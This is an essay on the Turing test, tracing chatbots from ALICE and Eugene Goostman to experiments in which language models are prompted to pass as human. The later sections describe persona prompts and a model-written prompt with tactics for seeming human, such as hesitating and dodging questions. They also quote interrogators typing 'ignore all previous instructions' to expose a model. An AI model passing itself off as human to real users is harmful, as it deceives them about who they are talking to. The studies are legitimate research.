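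All this made the rules more powerful, but their writers still had to guess which words would reveal a speaker's meaning. Wilcox and Wilcox (2013) showed in *Making it Real* how they would refine a rule that answers declarations of love with "That is sweet of you."

- The pattern `I * love * you` looks for the three words in that order with anything in between. It also matches "I love steak and I hate you."
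- Allowing no more than two words in each gap rules that sentence out, but the pattern still matches "I do not love you."
- Excluding sentences that contain "not" takes care of that one.

The improved rule would still thank someone for saying "I would love you to leave." An author could add an exception for that too, and then look for the next failure. The Wilcoxes acknowledged that their system could not understand meaning in general, but wrote that an author could create patterns to catch particular meanings, and that this was often close enough.

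Cleverbot stored what people typed to it and reused their lines when they seemed roughly appropriate, which avoided the labor of writing rules. It had 45 million lines by 2011 and, according to Wilcox, over 50 million in 2014. He thought it was very good at short exchanges on no particular subject. But its lines came from a great many people, so it might sound like a married nurse in one message and a schoolboy in the next. Wilcox and Wilcox called the result a "contradictory mash-up".

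Even with a consistent character, Cleverbot would have fallen short. Its 50 million lines probably include a good answer to most remarks, but to recognize that answer reliably, the program must take account of what the other person means and what both of them have already said. Wilcox made much the same point when he said that Cleverbot's algorithm was not good enough to find what it needed in its "sludge pile". Storing more lines increases the chance that a good reply exists, but it also gives the program more bad ones to choose from.

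Joan, an earlier program by Cleverbot's creator, Rollo Carpenter, did slightly better than its rivals at the 2006 contest. One judge found it more coherent than the other programs but still "very obviously a program", according to MIT Technology Review's *how to be human* (2006). Another judge, the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, was disappointed by how little progress he had seen since he last judged the contest in 2001. None of the programs could keep a conversation flowing for long in the 25 minutes available.

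### Where written rules work

Shah thought programs like ALICE had a long way to go in open conversation but were already succeeding at narrower jobs. Her example was Anna, a chatbot on IKEA's website that helped customers find products and prices. The company that supplied the technology said Anna held 20,000 conversations a day in six languages.

Canned replies work much better for a chatbot like Anna. Suppose that shoppers type only 10,000 different remarks and that these follow Zipf's law. Replies to the 5,000 most common would cover about 93% of the input, compared with 63% if there were a million possible remarks. Conversations are also shorter. A customer who needs three good replies would get all three about 80% of the time, and the other customers could use the search box or telephone the store.

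A shop also has different aims from a contestant. Nobody needs to believe that Anna is a person, and a customer who asks the price of a bookcase twice wants the same answer both times. Fixed replies help here because the company can check them in advance. Written rules make the most sense where the subject is limited, mistakes are easy to correct and the owner cares exactly what the program says.

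### HAL and the trainer's keyboard

HAL's makers wanted to avoid written rules entirely, but its conversations broke down too. They are harder to judge than ALICE's because HAL's trainer was trying to help. In the transcript of the "18-month-old" HAL, the trainer says that daddy is at work, and HAL replies, "daddy work byebye". When she confirms that daddy has gone to work, HAL says, "daddy work byebye byebye". A little later, HAL says "ball now park", the trainer agrees to pack the ball, and HAL replies, "ball now park mommy". Both times, HAL mostly repeated its previous message with one more word. A parent would happily keep talking to a toddler who did this, but an adult stranger would soon run out of things to say.

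HAL could at least learn, and its makers hoped that enough teaching would take it from there to adult conversation. However, a person had to type the lessons. Someone who types 40 words a minute for 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year, produces

40 × 60 × 2,000 = 4.8 million words

A real trainer would have managed far less, since she also had to read and correct HAL's messages. The company's later experience fits this estimate. By 2010 its most experienced copies of the program had histories of hundreds of thousands of sentences, or a few million words at most, at five or six words per sentence.

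Vocabulary was not necessarily the obstacle. Treister-Goren and Hutchens reported that HAL met half a dozen new words per page. At that rate, it would have met 20,000 words in about 3,300 pages, which one person could type in a few months.

Learning how words go together takes much longer. There are 400 million ways to pair 20,000 words, and 4.8 million words of text contain at most 4.8 million different pairs, or just over 1% of the total. Most of the missing pairs are nonsense, but a program that has seen neither "purple therefore" nor "purple teapot" needs a way to tell that only the second is likely. HAL grouped similar words into classes to do this. It is impossible to say whether its method would have worked on an adult vocabulary, because the company never published the details and HAL never reached that level.

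Language models learn from far more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 225 billion words. One trainer typing at full speed would need about 47,000 years to enter that much text. Later models have used trillions of tokens. People wrote this text for their own reasons, so nobody had to type it to teach the models.

HAL's makers could have trained it on books as well. The part of HAL that predicted the next symbol needed only text, and Hutchens had already trained a similar model on Sherlock Holmes stories. But they wanted HAL to learn through conversation and correction, as they believed children do, so it could learn only as fast as a few people could type. Even a library of books might not have helped enough, because HAL's learning methods may have been too weak to learn from them and the computers of 2001 would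 have struggled with so much text.

Children complicate this explanation because they learn to talk from far fewer than 225 billion words. Estimates vary, but a child hears perhaps several million words a year, about as many as a very diligent trainer could have typed. HAL was given roughly as many words as a child, but it had no senses and learned only from typed characters and corrections. A child can also see a ball, reach for it, drop it and notice where other people are looking when they say its name. It took almost twenty years before programs that learned mainly from text could make up for the lack of such experience by learning from much more text.

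## What the contest results showed, 1994 to 2019

The Loebner Prize ran every year from 1991 to 2019. It is hard to tell from the results whether chatbots got better at passing for people, because the organizers kept changing the length of the conversations, the number of judges and the way judges compared programs with people. Abdul-Kader and Woods (2015), in *Survey on Chatbot Design Techniques in Speech Conversation Systems*, wrote that the standard of entries kept improving, but they gave no measurements. Their table of winning techniques shows a lot of repetition. PC Therapist won in 1995 with the methods it had used in 1991, and ALICE won in 2004 with those it had used in 2000.

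AI was advancing in other areas, but few researchers entered the contest. Salon quoted James Moor, the Dartmouth philosopher who organized the 2000 contest, as writing that many AI scientists had little use for the Turing test because their projects had nothing to do with human language.

### The medals

The best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, but none ever won silver or gold. According to the news report *ALICE victorious in AI challenge*, a program would win the silver medal and $25,000 if it convinced half the judges in typed conversation that it was human. The gold medal and $100,000 grand prize required an extra test of sound and pictures.

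### From ALICE to Ultra Hal

Until 2003, each judge talked to one hidden partner at a time, according to Shah (2016), who helped organize several later contests. ALICE won in 2001 under that format. According to the University of Miami handout, ALICE scored a total of 14, the two programs tied for second place scored 10 each, and the two human confederates scored 19 and 24. A judge rated ALICE above a person only once.

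ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* reported that nine judges at the 2003 contest spent five minutes with each of ten programs and two people. One judge rated the winner, Juergen Pirner's Jabberwock, "probably a human". The next year the organizers made the test much harder. Each judge questioned a program and a person side by side for more than 20 minutes, and each program faced only four judges.

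ALICE won for the third time in 2004, but the highest score any judge gave a program fell from 48 that year to 28 in 2006. Shah and Warwick (2008), in *Turing Test*, concluded that the programs appeared to be getting worse. Shah (2009), in *2008 Loebner Prize*, blamed the new format of side-by-side conversations. That format may explain why scores were low, but it can't explain why they fell between 2004 and 2006, because both contests used it. In 2006 Loebner also made messages appear one character at a time, which may have helped judges identify the programs. The drop could also be luck, because the highest score is one judge's rating of one program.

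Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky, which reused people's lines as Cleverbot did, came third in 2003 and second in 2004, then won in 2005 and 2006 under the names George and Joan. This looked like evidence of progress, since a program that gains more material every year might well improve, but in 2007 Carpenter's entry came last of three. Ultra Hal won that year. Nobody recorded any scores, so we know only that the judges preferred it to two other programs. In 2006 Loebner had told MIT Technology Review that he didn't expect any program to pass in his lifetime, and none had won his grand prize when he died in 2016.

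### From Elbot to Mitsuku

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran the 2008 contest at the University of Reading. They thought the programs weren't ready for 20-minute conversations, so they cut the time to five minutes, which each judge divided between a program and a person. More than 100 people aged 8 to 64 helped choose the finalists. One program invited its judge to ask which was larger, an orange or the moon. When the judge asked about a house and a mouse instead, the program answered incorrectly.

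The final had 12 judges, three times as many as in the previous four years. Elbot, written by Fred Roberts, fooled three of them and won. Eugene Goostman, which posed as a Ukrainian boy, fooled one, a journalist who mistook the human, a non-native English speaker, for the machine. ALICE had also qualified but dropped out because the organizers couldn't set it up in time, according to IOL's *UK university holds AI test*.

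From 2010 judges had 25 minutes for each pair. Suzette, the Wilcoxes' chatbot, won that year and fooled a judge, which sounds impressive after such a long conversation. But suppose a program has only a 10% chance of fooling each judge. With four judges, the probability that it fools at least one is

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 0.34

A fairly weak program would therefore manage it about one year in three.

Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won in 2013 and every year from 2016 to 2019. By then the organizers were choosing finalists by scoring their answers to a fixed list of questions. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) includes a program called Aidan, which earned two points for answering "Good afternoon" with "nice to meet you". When asked whether it consented to a recording of the conversation, it replied "really, tell me more" and got no points. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published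 in 1966, used similar stock replies.

The last contest, in 2019, dropped the Turing test format. There were no human confederates, and visitors to an exhibition in Swansea spent four days chatting with 17 programs that they knew were programs. Mitsuku's fifth win showed that people liked it better than its rivals.

### Cleverbot in Guwahati

The highest figure from these years came from outside the prize, at a 2011 festival in Guwahati, India, where voters rated Cleverbot 59.3% human. They rated the human participants only 63.3% human, so Cleverbot seemed to be just four points behind them.

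The total of 1,334 votes, far more than in any Loebner contest, is misleading because only 30 people acted as judges. The other votes came from an audience, so many people were reacting to the same few conversations. One funny reply from Cleverbot could win it many votes at once. The low rating for the humans also suggests that the voters had trouble recognizing a human being.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

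In June 2014, Warwick announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, had become the first machine to pass the Turing test. Its persona was a 13-year-old from Odessa who owned a guinea pig. Judges could attribute gaps in its knowledge to the persona's age and flaws in its English to the persona's nationality.

In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015) described the test they held at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each questioned five programs, each alongside a different person, for five minutes per pair. The organizers told them that each pair had one human and one machine, but let them label each partner "human", "machine" or "unsure". Ten judges did not label Eugene a machine. The organizers counted this as a 33% success rate, above the 30% they took from Turing's forecast.

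Many reports put it more strongly. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* stated that the program had convinced ten judges that it was a real person, even though the article was about a professor who disputed the result. Warwick and Shah's account shows that only six of the ten judges called Eugene human, while the other four were unsure.

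Four of those six also called the person human, although they knew that one partner had to be a machine. Only two judges mistook the machine for the human and the human for the machine, which is the mistake a judge must make for a machine to win the three-party game.

The published verdicts allow a rough estimate of Eugene's win rate if every judge had been forced to choose:

- Three judges would probably have chosen Eugene. Two had called it human and the person a machine, and one had called the person a machine but was unsure about Eugene.
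- Seven gave both partners the same label, so they might have split evenly.
- The other 20 leaned toward the person.

That gives Eugene about 6.5 wins in 30, or 22%. Chance would be 50%.

Shieber (2014), in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, objected that the judges did much better than chance, identifying Eugene correctly about two-thirds of the time. The conversations were also short. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist who served as a judge, estimated that he might have had only four or five exchanges with each partner.

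Shieber thought Eugene used the same tricks as ELIZA, and quoted a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as evidence. When Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Eugene said it couldn't make a choice right now and asked Aaronson where he was from. When asked how many legs a camel has, it said "something between 2 and 4". Aaronson pointed out in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* that Turing's own examples of machine conversation included a discussion of Mr. Pickwick and Christmas.

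Warwick and Shah had a reasonable answer to some of this. Turing did specify five minutes, and a judge who is unsure has not made "the right identification". They could have claimed a higher figure, since three more judges recognized Eugene as a machine but failed to recognize the person as human. Their strongest case is that Eugene fulfilled Turing's forecast 14 years late. But Turing's interrogator has to say which partner is which, and the 22% estimate suggests that Eugene would have fallen short under that rule.

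### What 30 judges can show

Even if we accept the organizers' count, ten judges out of 30 is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. If *p* is the observed share and *n* the number of judges, one standard formula for the interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

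where *z* is 1.96. For *p* = 1/3 and *n* = 30, the interval runs from 19% to 51%. At the bottom of that range, judges would usually spot the program. At the top, they would be guessing. The 30% line made the result look more decisive than it was, because nine judges would have been exactly 30%. One judge's verdict took Eugene past it.

If we count only the six judges who called Eugene human, the interval runs from 10% to 37%. That rules out chance but doesn't show whether Eugene would fool 30% of judges in the long run. The organizers would have needed about 340 judges to measure a rate of one-third to within five percentage points.

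Warwick and Shah saw the best program's results improve steadily from 2008 to 2014. The organizers' blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (2014) credits Eugene with 25% in 2008, 29% at another event in 2012 and 33% in 2014. But the 25% appears to be Elbot's result, since Eugene fooled only one of 12 judges that year. Three programs took part in both 2008 and 2014, which allows a fairer comparison.

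| Program | Judges fooled in 2008, out of 12 | Judges who failed to identify it in 2014, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Elbot | 3 (25%, interval 9–53%) | 8 (27%, interval 14–44%) |
| Ultra Hal | 1 (8%, interval 1–35%) | 4 (13%, interval 5–30%) |
| Eugene Goostman | 1 (8%, interval 1–35%) | 10 (33%, interval 19–51%) |

Elbot's score hardly changed in six years. Eugene's score rose a lot, and its developers had improved how it managed a conversation. However, the intervals for Eugene's two scores overlap, and the 2014 figures include judges who were unsure.

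### What moved the scores

The test format strongly affected the results. Cleverbot was rated 59.3% human in Guwahati. Three years later, at the Royal Society in London, each judge could compare it directly with a person, and only two of the 30 judges failed to identify it as a machine. The versions may have differed, but Cleverbot is unlikely to have become that much worse in three years.

Shah, Warwick and two colleagues tried to measure the effect of side-by-side comparison at Bletchley Park in 2012, using five programs and 30 judges. *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence* reports that judges failed to identify the machine in seven of 30 one-to-one tests (23%), but in only eight of 60 side-by-side tests (13%). The difference could easily be luck, but it is suggestive because judges in the side-by-side tests had to split their five minutes between two partners and so had less time to catch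 the machine.

Longer conversations probably hurt the programs too. Elbot fooled a quarter of its judges in a few minutes. A program that did as well in a long contest with four judges would have about a 26% chance of fooling at least two, enough for a silver medal. Over ten such contests, it would have only about a 5% chance of never doing so. Most contests from 2004 to 2018 had long conversations and four judges, and nobody won silver. But those panels also included many specialists, so conversation length may not be the only reason.

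Even an expert on robotics was among the judges who called Eugene human in 2014. Judges' decisions may have depended as much on what they wanted from a conversation as on what they knew. In 2011 the Loebner Prize added a panel of young judges, who ranked the adults' winner, Rosette, last of the four finalists. Tutor, which the adults had ranked last, tied for first.

Eugene's persona seems to have helped, though perhaps less than critics assumed. Four of the six judges who called Eugene human thought they were talking to someone whose first language wasn't English. Only one described a teenage boy, and another thought Eugene was an adult native speaker. The persona was not enough by itself, since Eugene had done much worse in 2008.

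Eugene's habit of taking over the conversation may have mattered more. Warwick and Shah noticed that Eugene kept asking questions and often had more to say than the person in the same test, who had no incentive to be interesting. One judge told Eugene about living in "a prison of abstractions". Eugene answered, "Tell me more about Prison. I like to learn about different places!" The person in that test managed only two replies in five minutes, and the judge decided that Eugene was the human.

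Mitsuku's winning streak is the best evidence that ability affected the results. If the four finalists had been equally good every year, the 2016 winner would have had only a one-in-16 chance of also winning the next two contests. Mitsuku was probably better than the other chatbots, but it came last in the 2014 final and never won the silver medal, even in the years it beat them.

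## What changed when language models took the test

Mitsuku won its last Loebner Prize in 2019 using handwritten rules. The programs that later passed for people were language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They resemble HAL more than ALICE because their training combines prediction with human approval.

### How a language model produces a reply

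A language model treats a conversation as an unfinished piece of text. The software that runs the model joins its instructions to everything both parties have typed so far. The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that ends the message. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a differently worded answer each time. This makes verbatim repetition, which revealed so many earlier chatbots as machines, much less of a problem.

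Suppose a visitor has asked who Aristotle was and now types "Who taught him?" ALICE needed a category for that wording, another for Aristotle's teacher, and a stored name to connect them. A language model instead computes, for each token, how much to draw on every earlier token, and training has adjusted those calculations so that "him" can draw on "Aristotle". "Plato" then gets a high probability because the training text often links the two names. "Did he study under anyone?" leads to the same name without a botmaster writing another category. The model can also produce a wrong name, since it ranks continuations by probability and doesn't look anything up.

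The probabilities come from training. Engineers run the network on a passage of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token less surprising. Surprise is the same quantity, −log₂ P, that Hutchens used to choose among MegaHAL's sentences. If an adjustment raises the probability of the right token from 1 in 8 to 1 in 4, the surprise falls from 3 bits to 2. MegaHAL counted which words followed which, but a language model can't store a separate count for every long sequence, so it improves mainly by picking up patterns that apply to many sentences.

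After this first stage, a model may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices:

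P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, and penalize it if its predictions move too far from those it learned from text.

HAL balanced prediction against approval each time it composed a reply, but developers build that balance into a language model during training. A preference between two whole replies is also much less precise feedback than the corrections HAL's trainer made.

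| | ALICE | HAL | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to each reply | The current sentence, ALICE's last sentence and the topic | The preceding symbols, and the trainer's past reactions | The instructions and the whole conversation, up to a length limit |
| How it forms the reply | Finds a matching pattern and fills in the template | Looks for symbols that are both likely and likely to earn approval | Draws one token at a time from its predictions |
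| Where its knowledge comes from | Categories written by botmasters | Lessons typed by trainers | A vast body of existing text, then human feedback |
| What a correction changes | One category | HAL's general models of language and approval | The parameters, in a later round of training |
| An unfamiliar remark | Often gets a default reply | Often gets babble or a familiar fragment | Gets a new reply, which may be wrong |

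Training on human feedback makes the Turing test harder for a language model to pass. People who compare replies tend to favor helpful, polite and complete ones, but few strangers write that way in a casual chat. Developers also train most chatbots to admit that they are AI. To pass for a person, a language model needs instructions to behave differently.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested how much those instructions matter. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They released their first results in 2025 and published the paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with a longer follow-up test in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

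Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human being compared with the program. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes before choosing which partner was human. Messages could have at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the programs' replies to imitate typing. A typical conversation had about eight messages and lasted just over four minutes.

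The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a version of ELIZA, which was included as a check on the interrogators. If they couldn't tell even ELIZA from a person, a language model's 50% win rate would mean only that they weren't trying or that the game was too hard.

All the language models received a basic prompt telling them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator they were human. It also described the game, recent news and some things the participants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also received a persona prompt, which told them to adopt the character and style of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an earlier study, so the experiment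 measured how well the models did with a prompt already known to work.

The table gives each program's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person. The 95% intervals use Wilson's formula and are slightly too narrow, because each interrogator judged several games.

| Program | Students | Online workers | Overall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 67–78% |
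| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 50–62% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 15–30% |

Guessing can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate. Interrogators who guess will choose the machine half the time, so guessing pulls every win rate toward 50%. It can raise a weak program's rate, but not above 50%. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 23% of interrogators who chose ELIZA were all guessing. Just as many would have guessed correctly, so 46% of all verdicts would be guesses. The interrogators who weren't guessing would then have chosen GPT-4.5 about 93% of the time.

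The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker. Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, a standard that is easier to meet with a small sample. LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games against students, which is compatible with a true win rate from 36% to 55%. The students may have been slightly better than chance at spotting it.

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate raises a different problem. It is well above 50%, so the interrogators were evidently responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and people. Anyone who knew about the pattern could have reversed every verdict and been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen replied that people also differ in how human they seem in a short chat. If two people played against each other, one might win far more than half the games, but that wouldn't mean the winner wasn't human.

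### What the interrogators asked

The interrogators mostly made small talk rather than asking the kinds of questions Turing imagined, about sonnets, sums and chess. They asked about everyday activities or personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked directly whether the other party was human. They tested awareness of surroundings, such as the weather, in 13%, and knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

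The most accurate interrogators tried something odd, such as typing nonsense or telling the other party to "ignore all previous instructions". The 1991 Loebner contest had banned such tricks. Few people used them in Jones and Bergen's games, and those who did may have been better interrogators in other ways too.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful for telling a language model from a person. People have written a great deal about what it feels like to fall in love or have the wind on your face, and language models have learned from that writing.

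Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and some said they could "just tell". Their verdicts were more reliable when they had noticed how a witness handled questions, or had judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. That last clue would not have worked with ALICE, whose ignorance usually showed that it was a program.

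Neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people better at the task.

### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

A study in New Zealand had an almost opposite result. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier experiments had departed from Turing's instructions, especially by stopping after five minutes. Turing mentioned five minutes in his forecast, not in his description of the game. The researchers therefore set no time limit, and they also ran Turing's original man-and-woman game as a baseline.

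Interrogators and contestants played 37 games of each kind from separate rooms at the University of Canterbury. The interrogators picked out the man only 43% of the time, no better than chance. They identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 games, giving it a win rate of 3%, far below ELIZA's 23% in California.

The interrogators needed about 14 minutes on average to identify the machine and 24 minutes to decide between the man and the woman. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues concluded that a short limit keeps interrogators from questioning the contestants as much as they would like, and that claims that language models had passed the test were unsupported.

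However, their instructions gave GPT-4-Turbo an odd style. The prompt told it to be a student at the university and make frequent grammatical errors, but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences". It was told to chat casually but seldom end a reply with a question. A student who chatted this way would seem strange, so the prompt may have helped the interrogators as much as the unlimited time did.

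### Prompt, model, time and judges

The effect of the prompt is the easiest to measure, because Jones and Bergen tested the same models with and without the persona on the same people. Adding the persona, a few lines of instruction, raised LLaMa's win rate by 18 percentage points and GPT-4.5's by 37, enough for both models to pass a test they otherwise failed.

When prompted with the persona, GPT-4.5 beat LLaMa by 17 points, but without it the two did about equally well. GPT-4.5 was therefore better at playing a persona it was given, but no better at working out one for itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen similarly suggested that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

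GPT-4o's results show that comparing experiments can be misleading. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an earlier study by Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, interrogators spoke to one partner at a time. According to Jones and Bergen, these interrogators judged GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona. The rate fell to 21% in the later study, where GPT-4o had no persona and competed with a person. Because both conditions changed, the results don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

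Jones and Bergen tested Temtsin and colleagues' explanation in the follow-up, recruiting 205 more people from Prolific. They made every game last the full 15 minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. ELIZA won 17%.

The longer games didn't expose the models, even though they lasted slightly longer than the average game in New Zealand. In Temtsin and colleagues' own data, too, the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator got it right. The extra time probably still gave interrogators at least a small advantage. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though either drop could be luck. GPT-5's 59% can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's 76% among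 online workers in the five-minute games, because both the model and the time limit had changed.

Students did better than online workers against all six versions of the programs. They asked more logic and math questions, but were also more accurate with nearly every other kind. They may have benefited from talking to fellow students, who could discuss slang or the best places for lunch on campus. In a three-party test, a program's score depends on both the interrogator and the human it competes against, and the two groups differed in both.

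The most likely remaining reasons for GPT-4-Turbo's failure are the prompt and the model, although the laboratory setting may have made the interrogators more careful. GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, won only 21% of its games without a persona. At that rate, GPT-4-Turbo would have won about eight of its 37 games instead of one, so something else in the New Zealand test must have lowered its score. Repeating that test with a more casual prompt could show whether the prompt was responsible.

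### The Finnish test

A test in Finland in May 2026 came close to doing this with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected the model to fail, partly because there is much less Finnish than English text to learn from. Written Finnish also differs a good deal from spoken Finnish, and most of the people who signed up already used language models.

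The researchers set no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges wrote a question, saw a person's answer and the model's answer side by side, and repeated this at least three times. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges were right, 16 were wrong, and three were so unsure that they were counted as undecided.

The researchers had asked the model to write its own persona prompt, which described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The prompt also included warnings against lists, constant friendly agreement and understanding everything too quickly. This weakens Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out what would make them seem human, at least for newer models when asked directly. The model's training text may have included accounts of earlier Turing tests.

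The result is encouraging for the model but imprecise. Without the undecided judges, it is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from 35% to 67%. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was and asked it to write about as much, which removed length as a clue. Judges saw both answers together, so they couldn't compare how fast the two replied.

Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. In the 23 exchanges where they gave this reason, they were right twice, wrong 15 times, and undecided six times. One judge asked what advice each respondent would give their 10-year-old self. One answer recommended starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other said not to stress so much about what other people think. The judge thought the second was human because it left out a comma and used a casual verb form, but the model had written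 it.

### Harder and different tests

Other researchers made the task harder by having a model imitate a specific person. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (*Who are you?*, 2026) gave a language model access to ten years of private messages written by one of the researchers. The researcher's friends and colleagues then chatted with both the researcher and the model, and correctly identified the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the model competed with a friend who was also imitating the researcher, and the model won seven.

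Neither result is distinguishable from chance. With 20 rounds, the friends' true accuracy could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The game also gave players a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to stop them from asking what someone had given them for their birthday. This was a sensible way to start a conversation, but it protected the model from the questions a friend would naturally ask, much as the topic rule protected programs in 1991.

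In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), groups of four chatted for three minutes, and then every member, human or AI, tried to identify the humans. The experiment involved 17 people and 19 language models, and participants sometimes mistook a model for a person. A group chat could suit a program, because the program can let others do most of the talking, but it also has to follow several speakers at once.

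Passing as human was harder in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. Human judges correctly classified 73% of the recorded dialogues, including 84% of those in which a person talked to a machine. Turing's game excluded voice, but a program needs a convincing voice to replace a person on the telephone.

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study. It compared people with 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colors, using 1,916 human judges and 72,191 tests. The "narrowing gap" in the title suggests a less complete success than GPT-4.5's 73%.

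### Did the interrogators miss the clues?

An interrogator may fail to identify the machine because its words are just like a person's, or because they differ in ways the interrogator doesn't notice. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected written responses to short stories about topics such as lying and irony, and asked more than 3,800 people to tell human responses from those of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

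GPT-5's answers were harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's were. On a scale where zero means guessing, people's ability to pick the human answer fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. But a simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still identified the source correctly 93% of the time for GPT-5, down from 98% for GPT-4. These were single written answers, so the result may not apply to live conversation.

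*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from live conversations in Jones and Bergen's experiment. The original interrogators had judged 55% of the pairs correctly. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged 78% and 76% correctly. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable the words are, scored 89%.

So the text could still be distinguished from a person's, even when the interrogators were at chance. The persona prompt cut Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% and the human interrogators' from 69% to 40%, but it hardly changed the accuracy of GPTZero, which analyzes word patterns rather than meaning. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model, while the two language models identified ELIZA every time.

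The language models that acted as judges were newer than those they judged, and may have learned from text those older models had written. They also could not ask questions of their own. In other experiments, AI judges did much worse. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. In the speech study, the best of nine AI judges was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

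Turing asked whether a human interrogator could identify the machine, so a model can pass his test even if a detector could have identified it. A pass therefore doesn't prove that the model talks as people do.

### Is the persona prompt a trick?

The persona prompt looks a lot like PARRY's excuse for talking oddly. An introverted young person who writes short, slangy messages can say very little without seeming suspicious. Temtsin and colleagues saw a "strong resemblance" between the persona in one of Jones and Bergen's earlier studies and Eugene Goostman. Interrogators had only a few minutes, and most spent them on small talk, which Wallace had always said was the easiest part of conversation.

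Unlike PARRY and Eugene, whose characters covered for things they couldn't do, GPT-4.5 needed a persona mostly because it was otherwise too knowledgeable or too polished to pass for an ordinary student. Turing expected this problem, and the player in his sample game gets a sum wrong.

The prompt also specified far less than the hand-written rules behind Eugene. It described a character in ordinary English, and the model had to use that description to produce suitable replies to questions nobody had anticipated, which ALICE could not have done.

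Jones and Bergen defend the test mainly by pointing to its three-party format. A program can't pass just by seeming plausible, because it has to seem more human than a real person in about half the games. They concluded that models may fail for superficial reasons but can't succeed on tricks alone.

That goes slightly too far. The Finnish judge who was persuaded by a missing comma was comparing the model with a real person, and the person lost despite giving more specific advice. If interrogators rely on a superficial sign of humanity, a program that displays it can beat a person who doesn't. Jones and Bergen wondered whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. An experiment could easily test this, and if people did match it, part of GPT-4.5's lead would be due to the character rather than the model.

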